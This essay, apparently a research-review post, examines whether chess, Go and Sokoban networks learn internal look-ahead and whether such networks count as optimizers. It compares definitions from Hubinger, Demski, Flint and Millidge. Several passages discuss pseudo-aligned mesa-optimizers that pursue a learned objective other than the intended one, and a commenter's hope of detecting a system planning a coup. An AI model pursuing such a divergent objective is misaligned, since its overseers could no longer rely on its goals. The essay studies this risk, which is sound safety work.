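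The Sokoban network's procedure is a form of search because it chooses between routes, though it compares them crudely. It tends to favour shorter routes because they usually connect the box to the target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the channels add up the steps in each route. Still, no one has shown as much for Leela. The Sokoban network learned this procedure without a search program to imitate, so search targets are not necessary for a network to learn to look ahead.

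Researchers have explained some smaller networks even more thoroughly. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, recovered the algorithm a transformer uses to find paths in small binary trees. This shows that the type of network used in T82 can learn a multi-step pathfinding procedure. Bush and colleagues consider the task much simpler than planning in Sokoban. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of search targets, because this network has to produce the path itself, while T82 only has to produce the first move.

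### Adding future positions to the training labels

T82's training labels never included the rook's arrival on h4, but the chess system DiffuSearch learned from labels that include future positions. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish to find the best move in a position, then the best reply, and so on. Each training example contained four moves and the three positions between them.

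The network is trained to fill in hidden parts of this sequence. To choose a move, it starts with the current position and an otherwise blank sequence, which it fills in over 20 rounds. In each round, it erases the entries it predicted with the least confidence and predicts them again, so a prediction about a later position can change the first move. Ye and colleagues compared this network with a one-step policy that had the same basic design and about 7 million parameters but was trained only to predict Stockfish's best move.

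| Player | Training games | Elo | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy | 10,000 | 1075 | 4.0% | 22.1% |
| One-step policy with search | 10,000 | 1186 | 6.9% | 27.3% |
| DiffuSearch | 10,000 | 1728 | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| One-step policy | 100,000 | 1467 | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| One-step policy with search | 100,000 | 1469 | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| DiffuSearch | 100,000 | 1995 | 58.5% | 48.7% |

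Trained on 10,000 games, DiffuSearch is 653 points stronger than the one-step policy. It also beats the same policy guided by 100 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, but that is a weak opponent because the tree search helps the policy so little. With 100,000 games, it adds only 2 points, whereas AlphaZero's search added 693 in DeepMind's tournament. Ye and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because errors in the value network accumulate as the search goes deeper.

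It is tempting to conclude that the one-step policy had hardly any look-ahead, since so much improvement was available from adding it. But another experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests a different explanation for most of the gain. They kept Stockfish's choice of the first move and varied the rest of the sequence:

| What the labels contain | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Best move only | 22.1% |
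| Best move, then random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Best move, then random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Best move, then Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

About 90% of the improvement remains when the later moves are random. Looking ahead requires good moves for both sides, because a sacrifice makes sense only if the follow-up is right. Random continuations can't teach a network to find those moves, but they can teach it how each move changes the board, and a network that has seen only 10,000 games may still have a lot to learn about this. Labels with future positions but no later moves did about as well as the full sequence, with 41.2% agreement, while labels with only future moves lowered agreement to 15.1%.

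The way the network produces its answer also matters. A network that Ye and colleagues trained to output the whole sequence at once agreed with Stockfish 20.6% of the time, slightly less than the one-step policy. One that wrote the sequence from left to right, starting with the first move, agreed 27.4% of the time. So besides labels about the future, the network needs a way to let future positions influence the first move.

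Even DiffuSearch's predictions of future play are unreliable at this scale. The last of its four predicted moves is legal only about half the time. Ye and colleagues report that more data makes its predicted positions far more accurate, with over 90% of them valid and consistent with the preceding move.

These results are weak evidence about how much T82 looks ahead. The one-step policy solved at most 20.8% of the puzzles, while T82's policy solves 88.6% of DeepMind's set. T82 also has about 15 times as many parameters, and a small network with little data may fail to learn look-ahead that a larger one would learn from the same kind of label. With ten times as many games, the rating gap fell from 653 points to 528, but the gap in puzzles solved grew from about 36 percentage points to 38. Nobody has tested whether adding future positions would help a network as strong as T82.

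### Recurrence, depth and the task

The training signal isn't the only thing that differs between these networks:

| Network | Training signal | Repeats its layers? | Evidence about future steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T82, chess | Search results | No | Uses squares of future moves in some sharp puzzles |
| Leela Zero, Go | Search results | No | Detects stones in a ladder's path |
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | Reward | Yes | Builds routes and chooses between them |
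| ResNet, Sokoban | Reward | No | Seems to build routes over its layers |
| DiffuSearch, chess | Best moves and future positions | Yes | Writes out later moves and positions |

Recurrence suits a procedure that repeats the same step, since the network has to learn the step only once, but it doesn't seem necessary. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks on Sokoban, again from reward alone. It has no memory and runs each block once per action, as T82 runs its layers. Probes for the boxes' routes became more accurate up to about the 10th block, and probes for the player's route up to about the 16th. One would expect this if the network first works out how to move the boxes and then how to walk to them. Interventions on its plans also worked, especially in the first block. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and in two of their four example levels the network had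 no successful plan by the 10th block.

Guez and colleagues varied the number of layers and the number of repeats while keeping their product at nine. One layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. Nine separate layers learned more slowly but ended up about as good, and eventually did better on medium-difficulty levels (94% against 91.5%). The single repeated layer has far fewer parameters, so it may have done worse because of limited capacity. All three versions carry memory from one action to the next, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without recurrence.

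Extra layers seem to help most when the training task makes use of them. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, DiffuSearch did worse than the one-step policy when both had one attention layer, did better with two, and kept improving as more were added. The one-step policy did not improve similarly, though Ye and colleagues think 10,000 games may have been too few for it to need the extra layers.

The game probably matters at least as much as the network's design. In Sokoban, mistakes are permanent, so a policy that ignores consequences does badly, and the generated levels are too varied to memorise. The rules are also local, so a small kernel can represent one step of a plan. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) gives some broader evidence from networks that refine their activations repeatedly before acting. On a navigation task, the best policy with a fixed number of refinements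 used eight. On a robotic task with rare events, a policy with one refinement scored higher (0.634) than the policies selected when up to eight were allowed (0.558). The paper didn't test for look-ahead, but the result shows that the value of more computation depends on the problem, so training does little to encourage look-ahead where a quick judgement earns the same reward.

### The missing control experiment

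To isolate the effect of search targets, researchers would need to train networks with T82's design on the same positions but with different labels. One network would learn the visit shares from a search, another the moves that human players chose, and a third only the game results. The researchers would then repeat the patching and ablation experiments on each network. Training several networks on each kind of label would show how much the results vary by chance.

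In a small Sokoban comparison, Guez and colleagues trained the same networks once from reward and once by imitating an expert. The larger network generalised better in both cases. But they measured the imitators only on their accuracy in predicting the expert's actions. They didn't report whether the imitators benefited from extra time to compute, and methods for reading a plan from the activations came later.

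In chess, playing strength would complicate the comparison. A network trained on human moves would probably play worse than T82 and solve fewer puzzles, so weaker signs of look-ahead might reflect its lower playing strength. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing networks at training stages where they solve the same number of puzzles, and by using only puzzles that all of them solve.

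Human moves also reflect search. A person who plays the knight to g6 has usually pictured the rook on h4, so a network that learns to predict the move is learning the result of that person's look-ahead. The result of a game likewise depends on what the players calculated. A commenter on Du's post described a Go network that was trained only to predict human moves but came to represent something like territory, which wasn't part of its labels. A chess network trained on human moves might similarly come to represent future moves. That would show that a network can learn look-ahead without a search program, but not that it can do so from labels produced without look-ahead.

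A stricter control would train a network on labels from a simple rule, such as choosing the move that wins the most material immediately, without considering any reply. Training would not reward this network for representing the rook's later arrival on h4, so patching that square should barely affect the score of the knight move. If patching h4 still had a large effect, the square would matter for some reason other than learned look-ahead, and the T82 results would need another explanation.

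## Whether a network that has absorbed a search is an optimizer

Most people would call AlphaZero's search an optimizer. Whether a network that learned from such a search is also an optimizer depends on the definition. Some of the main writers on the subject judge a system by what goes on inside it, and others by what it reliably brings about.

Three systems help to separate these meanings: AlphaZero running its search, Leela's policy network choosing each move in a single pass, and a hypothetical table that lists the move AlphaZero's search chose in each of a great many positions. The table plays exactly as AlphaZero does in those positions, so the two can differ there only in how they arrive at the move.

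### Searching by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition does not depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap, for example, was optimized by its designer to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself.

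Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible parameters for ones that reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*, and its criterion the *base objective*. If training produces a network that runs a search of its own, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word they translate as "below"), and the criterion it searches by is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective comes from training, which keeps whatever gave good results.

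They separate both from the *behavioural objective*, the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's choices. Any system has one, but it may be trivial. A bottle cap's could be to behave like a bottle cap.

AlphaZero is clearly an optimizer, because it searches through moves and their continuations and compares them by their average evaluations. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as hard-coded optimization, rather than something discovered in training, because programmers wrote the search. The table is clearly not an optimizer, since they say that a model which learns the right output separately for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer. We can't tell whether Leela's policy meets the definition until we know which algorithm the network runs.

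They did write, though, that if a simple network could be trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each move and play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. DeepMind's 270M transformer comes close to that description, although it learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of rewards. It plays well, but nobody has shown that it contains a tree search. Either the search is there but undiscovered, or playing chess well takes less search than they expected.

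Their reasoning is easiest to see in a toy model. Suppose a task comes in *N* kinds of situation, each requiring completely different play. Training has a budget of *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the range of policies still in contention. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on creating a search that contributes *x* bits of its own in every situation, and it spreads the remainder over the *N* situations as ready-made rules. Each situation then receives

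(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total, and training favours the *x* that makes this largest. Say that *P* is 1,000 and that a search costs 50 bits for every bit it contributes. With 10 situations, it is best to spend everything on rules, which gives 100 bits to each. With 100 situations, rules alone would give only 10 bits to each, while search alone gives 20.

Chess positions have a great deal in common, so far fewer of them call for completely different play than their astronomical number suggests. This weakens the apparent case for search. Hubinger and colleagues also note that *x* has a ceiling, because a learned algorithm has only so much computation available. In Leela's case, the ceiling is whatever fits into 15 layers. They add that when training uses vastly more computation than running the model does, it seems better for training to do most of the optimization and leave behind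 finely tuned heuristics. Leela's training does use vastly more computation than running the network.

They also give other reasons for and against expecting a network to learn a search. A network with limited parameters has to compress its policy, and a search is a compact way to store a complicated one. A strict limit on running time instead favors answers worked out in advance.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that building search into a system reduces the benefit of learning it. This applies less to Leela than it might seem, because training scores the policy on a single forward pass. Internal look-ahead that improves the prediction lowers the loss whether or not a search program runs afterwards.

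### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to this definition. He thinks "optimizer" covers two kinds of process that people should distinguish.

A selection process can try any option, get feedback on its quality, and then try another, and only its final output matters. One example is a program that improves a design by testing thousands of variants. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by its sensors along a single path, where every adjustment affects what it can do next. Calling a system a selection process describes how it works internally, while calling it a control process mostly describes how well it performs from the outside, whatever its workings.

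Demski uses chess programs as an example of selection inside control. A chess program such as AlphaZero is a controller because it has only one game to play and every move counts. It chooses each move by selection, examining many possibilities and evaluating them separately.

Leela's policy is a good controller. Whether it also performs selection again depends on how it works internally. The table performs no selection, but it controls a game as well as AlphaZero does while the game stays within its entries. Demski speculates about a measure of "control power" on which a bottle cap would score very low and a thermostat much higher, because a thermostat responds to what it senses. The table would presumably also score higher than the bottle cap, because it responds to each of the opponent's moves.

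He objects that a definition limited to selection leaves out some powerful things. A plant, for example, achieves complicated results in a complicated environment without, as far as anyone can tell, representing a target. He thinks systems start to seem like agents at some point before they contain a search. He doesn't claim that Hubinger and colleagues drew their line in the wrong place, and he says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

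### Movement towards a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization in terms of a whole physical system, without treating the optimizer as a separate thing. A system is an *optimizing system* if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Moving billiard balls have no such tendency, and if someone nudges one, they come to rest in different positions.

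In a chess example, a closed room contains a board, one of the three systems playing White, and a much weaker player playing Black. The targets are positions where White has given checkmate. Halfway through the game, someone reaches in and removes a white pawn. If White still usually wins, the room is an optimizing system.

A room containing AlphaZero or Leela's policy would pass easily. The table passes if it has entries for the disturbed position and those that follow, and otherwise it fails at once. An endgame tablebase, which is complete for positions with few enough pieces, would do as well as any search program. Under Flint's account, a room with a tablebase in it is therefore a robust optimizing system, although Hubinger and colleagues would say that nothing in the room, except perhaps the opponent, is an optimizer.

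Whether Leela is an optimizer depends on whether we mean the policy network alone or the full engine, which adds search. Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system, and one pass through Leela's policy is the same kind of process. When Jenner and colleagues overwrote the activations on h4 in a middle layer, the later layers didn't restore the right answer, whereas the square-root program would have. The full engine often does recover from a bad start, for instance when its search finds a winning move that the policy ranked too low.

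### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimization fits these systems most closely, because it is about when the optimizing happens. In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, he calls optimization *direct* if the system works out the best response for each new situation. Monte Carlo tree search is his standard example. Optimization is *amortized* if the system has used a dataset of problems and good solutions to learn a function that maps problems directly to solutions.

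A commenter found Millidge's equations confusing and proposed simpler ones. Adapted to chess, they are:

- Direct: the move in position *s* is argmax over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*).
- Amortized: the policy in position *s* is *f*(*s*; φ\*), where φ\* is the φ that minimises the average of *L*(π, *f*(*s*; φ)) over the training examples (*s*, π).

Here *Q* is the estimated value of a move, *f* is the network, φ its parameters, π the search target and *L* the loss. In the direct case, the program searches for the maximum of *Q* while choosing its move. In the amortized case, training searches beforehand for the φ that minimizes *L* over all the examples together, and the program only evaluates *f* when it chooses a move.

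By this standard AlphaZero is a hybrid. Its core search is direct, but learned functions guide which moves it tries and evaluate the positions it reaches. Leela's policy is amortized, and so is the table, which is the extreme case of a learned function that doesn't generalise.

| Definition | AlphaZero with search | Leela's policy alone | Table of search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search by an explicit objective | Yes, hard-coded | Unknown | No |
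| Selection | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes, where it has entries |
| Movement towards a target, over a whole game | Yes | Yes | Yes, where it has entries |
| Direct or amortized | Direct, with amortized parts | Amortized, perhaps with something direct inside | Amortized |

The definitions all count AlphaZero as an optimizer, but they disagree about a lookup table that stores all the results of its search without doing any searching. Leela's policy network lies between the two, and a definition based only on results can't be used to tell whether it is more like AlphaZero or the table.

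### Is AlphaGo a consequentialist?

Even for systems that search, the verdict can seem less clear than the table suggests. A consequentialist, here, chooses actions by their expected results. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, looks like one. It used a value network to estimate who would win, and it played out possible continuations to see where they led. It also had a policy network trained to predict human experts' moves. One reader was startled that AlphaGo was stronger with this network than without it. If judging moves by their consequences is so powerful, why would it help to add a component that only recognises what people usually play?

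The usual answer is that the policy network saves computation. A Go board has 361 points, so running the value network on every legal move at every position would be very slow. The policy network directs the search to a handful of moves, which the search still judges by where they lead. Another commenter added that the moves most worth examining aren't always the ones that look most likely to win, because some kinds of move usually fail but are occasionally excellent.

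This seems right, and it means the policy's role changes when Leela plays without search. In the full engine, the policy's probabilities guide which moves the search examines. Without search, those probabilities determine the move, and nothing examines the consequences unless the network does so internally.

Under a stricter proposal, a system is reward-driven only if most of its optimization comes from the search rather than the learned evaluations. One commenter thought AlphaZero might fail this test, since it remains very good without its tree search. Elo ratings can't settle this, because they show how much AlphaZero gains from search but have no zero point from which to measure the network's own contribution. That contribution also comes partly from earlier search, since the network learned its evaluations from games played with search.

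### What would count as an objective inside Leela

Calling Leela's policy an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues would require identifying a set of options in the network and the objective it uses to compare them.

The options that matter are lines of play, as the network represents them before it has settled on a move. The network scores each legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one, but that isn't enough to make the network an optimizer. If scoring one's outputs were sufficient, every image classifier would qualify, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers in general don't perform optimization. A commenter on a summary of Millidge's post pointed out that any transformer that always gives its most probable output is taking a maximum, and wondered whether direct optimizers differ in having a simple, unchanging evaluation function.

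In the full engine, the value output serves as the objective because, as Sandmann and colleagues describe, it predicts the result for each position the search reaches. It can't serve as the policy's objective in a single pass, because one shared stack of layers feeds both outputs and neither output receives the other's answer. The two also disagree on composed problems, where the policy chooses the winning move while the value output rates the position as far from won. If the policy compares lines by how well they end, it must use some other quantity, computed in the shared layers.

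Playing by the value output, by contrast, uses an external search one move deep. This search is a direct optimizer, with the legal moves as its options and the value output as its objective. The network is the same as before, and all the optimizing takes place in a loop that needs only a few lines of code.

The network's objective, if it has one, is not necessarily to win. The policy's base objective is to match the search's visit shares. A network that internally looked for wins would do well at this because the search favours winning moves too. The two objectives would conflict in a position where the search never tried the knight sacrifice, since the label would then favour the capture. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably beyond it. By that definition, a network whose objective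 was winning could be pseudo-aligned, even though Leela's developers want it to win.

Nobody has found such an objective. The nearest thing to a set of options is in puzzles with two promising first moves, where Cruz found that information about the later move on either branch affects the choice, but no experiment has identified a quantity that scores both branches on a common scale. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he expects any such search to be specific to chess and full of heuristics, and he says it could work without explicitly representing winning. One line might gain support because the king has no escape squares and another because it wins a rook, with each consideration affecting the output separately. The network would then be searching without the objective that the second half of the definition requires.

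Researchers could look for the missing quantity in the two-branch puzzles. It would have to measure how good a line's outcome is, using the same scale whether the line leads to mate, wins a queen or saves a draw. If swapping its values between two lines switched the network's preference, that would be good evidence of an explicit objective.

### Whether following one line is enough

Searching *through* possibilities implies that there is more than one. A network that follows the knight sacrifice to mate and then plays it has considered a future, but it hasn't chosen between futures. Demski's example of a guided missile is similar. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate how to reach it by formula, without trying any alternatives. Demski says that such a missile would lack a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, despite explicitly working out how to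 achieve something, though he isn't sure that real missiles work this way. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues demonstrated could also work without comparing alternatives.

A network that follows one promising line but keeps a safe move in reserve is harder to classify. It evaluates an option and can reject it. Demski calls a filter that accepts some things and rejects others the most basic form of selection, and says its power is limited because it gets only one round. A network that checks a single line would be about the weakest selector imaginable. If it tried a second line after the first failed, and then a third, it would be fair to call this search even if it never compared two lines.

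Comparing lines isn't quite enough to make a network an optimizer either. A network that recognises two familiar combinations at once also compares them in a sense, but it may do so without representing where the lines lead. The comparison counts only if each line's score depends on its outcome, so that changing the end of a line would change its score even when the opening moves look the same.

It isn't clear how much it matters whether such a network counts as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. They were worried about systems that consistently pursue an unsafe objective. They assumed that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network that reliably follows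 one line in every kind of position might be closer to what worried them than one that occasionally compares two lines near an exposed king.

### Objections to Millidge's distinction

In *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of Millidge's post, the forum user DragonGod suggested treating direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum, since sophisticated systems seem to combine them. Millidge would probably agree. He writes that people use both, acting mostly on autopilot but able to plan when a task is new and they have the energy, and he expects advanced AI to be a hybrid too. Each type can also influence the other, as AlphaZero's search and network do.

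Another commenter on the summary thought that a direct optimizer sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The ideas are close, but a mesa-optimizer is learned, and AlphaZero's search is a direct optimizer that isn't. Millidge treats mesa-optimization as the possibility that training an amortized system creates a direct optimizer inside the function it learns.

He thinks this possibility is real but limited. Direct optimizers typically need a lot of iteration and branching, and a network with a fixed-length pass and no recurrence has little room for either, so he considers it quite challenging to implement a powerful one there. One commenter replied that this is too confident. The commenter argued that people get the idea that search needs loops from ordinary computer programs, but nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and the range of possible feed-forward networks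 is very large. Someone else gave a deliberately silly example of a learner that can run either a standard search algorithm or a random procedure, and keeps whichever does better on the data. Like any amortized system, it learns from examples, yet it ends up searching.

The silly learner shows that the way a system was trained doesn't determine what it does at run time. "Amortized" describes where Leela's policy came from and leaves open what its 15 layers do. This objection is weaker against Millidge's claim, which was about *powerful* optimizers. A search over a few short lines of play might fit in one forward pass, but a search like AlphaZero's would not. Millidge also said he was fairly uncertain about this part of his argument.

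One commenter also objected that Millidge made amortized systems sound safer than they are. Millidge had written that their behaviour on new inputs is likely to stay close to their past behaviour. The commenter replied that anything can be described as modelling a distribution, and that Millidge was attributing the behaviour of current networks to amortized systems in general.

In a reply to another commenter, Millidge said that planning helps most when the actions are discrete, chance plays little part, and a planner can dismiss a branch without following it to the end, as is often possible in chess and Go. He knew of no good model for how to divide a fixed amount of computation between planning and learned responses. He also stressed that planning far ahead is hard because small errors multiply, so practical systems plan a short way ahead and replan after every step. Leela's policy also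 starts afresh on every turn, which may be one reason a short and unreliable look-ahead can still support strong play.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a network is an optimizer affects how it behaves in positions unlike any it has seen. Millidge says that a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour, while an amortized one depends on how well its learned function generalises. The comments on DragonGod's summary instead attribute the divergence to the amortized policy, which may look like a direct optimizer in familiar situations and then "diverge arbitrarily far" where the link between the policy and the objective breaks down. Both claims can be true because the first is about divergence from past behaviour and the second is about divergence from the objective. A direct optimizer may do something new in pursuit of its objective,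 while an amortized system tends to repeat the kind of thing it has done before, whether or not this still serves the objective.

The 9M transformer's rating dropped when the back-row pieces were shuffled, as one would expect of an amortized system. AlphaZero would also play worse, because it relies on learned evaluations, but its search applies the actual rules and can show that a natural-looking move loses a piece.

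Hubinger and colleagues worry about a different failure. Suppose a network learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. A chess network with an internal search and a slightly wrong objective would likewise play skilfully for something other than a win. Either failure could lower the network's rating, so someone would have to examine its moves to tell which had occurred.

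Extra computation also affects the two types differently. AlphaZero searches further when it has more time, but Leela's policy can't use extra time because its forward pass always has the same length. The Sokoban networks that solved more levels after waiting behave more like direct optimizers in this respect, even though they learned from reward alone.

According to Millidge, with unlimited computation a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would learn the best possible description of its data. Leela's policy would then predict the results of its training searches perfectly, including their mistakes, and play about as well as those searches but no better.

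A commenter objected that someone with unlimited computation would use it to produce better data rather than to fit the old data more closely. AlphaZero's training loop uses computation this way, which weakens Millidge's reassurance that amortized systems stay near their past behaviour. If the data come from a direct optimizer, any surprising solutions it finds become part of the past behaviour that the amortized system stays near.

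The last question is whether someone could replace a system's goal and keep its planning. Flint calls this *retargetability* and asks whether a microscopic change would give the system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Unlike a ball rolling into a valley, a robot that moves a vase to one place is highly retargetable, because changing a few entries in its memory would make it move the vase somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genetic code in all of its cells.

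AlphaZero seems close to the robot. If a programmer reversed the sign of every result and evaluation, the same search would look for ways to get checkmated, assuming the opponent also wanted to lose. But the swap would be imperfect because the value network learned from games in which both sides tried to win. Its estimates would be poor guides even with their signs reversed, and the policy would still favor moves that are good in ordinary chess. The search would be reliable only where it reached the end of the game. Even AlphaZero is therefore only partly retargetable, since what it has amortized doesn't transfer to the new goal.

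The lookup table resembles the tree, except that changing its goal would require redoing every search and rewriting every entry. Nobody has identified anything in Leela's policy that could be changed to give it a different goal. Steering can make T82 play more boldly, but this only changes which moves it tends to choose and doesn't show that it could plan towards something other than a good result.

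*Orthogonality is expensive* explains why training tends to produce systems like this. A planner with a separate goal has to search through solutions every time it acts, whereas a learned policy does that work once, during training. The policy can also exploit patterns that recur in its particular problem, and it needn't learn features of the environment that are irrelevant to its reward. These savings all make the goal harder to swap. For example, a network whose training never required it to force an opponent to give checkmate won't have learned how, wherever its goal is stored.

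### Jenner's view of what his result means for safety

Jenner considers the look-ahead result scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety, though he says his co-authors might disagree. He had hoped to obtain a simple, real example of learned search and to find out whether it arises naturally, but each of these was only about 10% of his motivation. They excited him less because he hadn't expected to find a search with a compact, explicit objective, which someone could in principle replace with a new goal. He says the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to that kind. His team didn't look for a replaceable goal in Leela, and he thinks it quite unlikely that one exists.

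A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if these methods worked on future systems that plan in the real world, researchers could identify the future actions that justify a system's present one. They might then learn whether it was planning a coup, even if it contained no explicit objective. Jenner conceded that explicit objectives might matter less for such uses than he had suggested, but he gave several reasons why the methods might not carry over. Chess favours look-ahead, as did his choice of puzzles, and he had the impression that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Chess also has simple, clearly defined states and moves, so researchers know what to look for inside the network. They can also use a stronger engine to find the right reason for a move, whereas they might not have a single case in which they knew why a system acting in the world did what it did.

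Jenner doubted that researchers understand even Leela well enough for this. He didn't think they could have learned from his results, for example, whether the network was trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning, though he was reasonably optimistic that they could find out with a lot more work on Leela.
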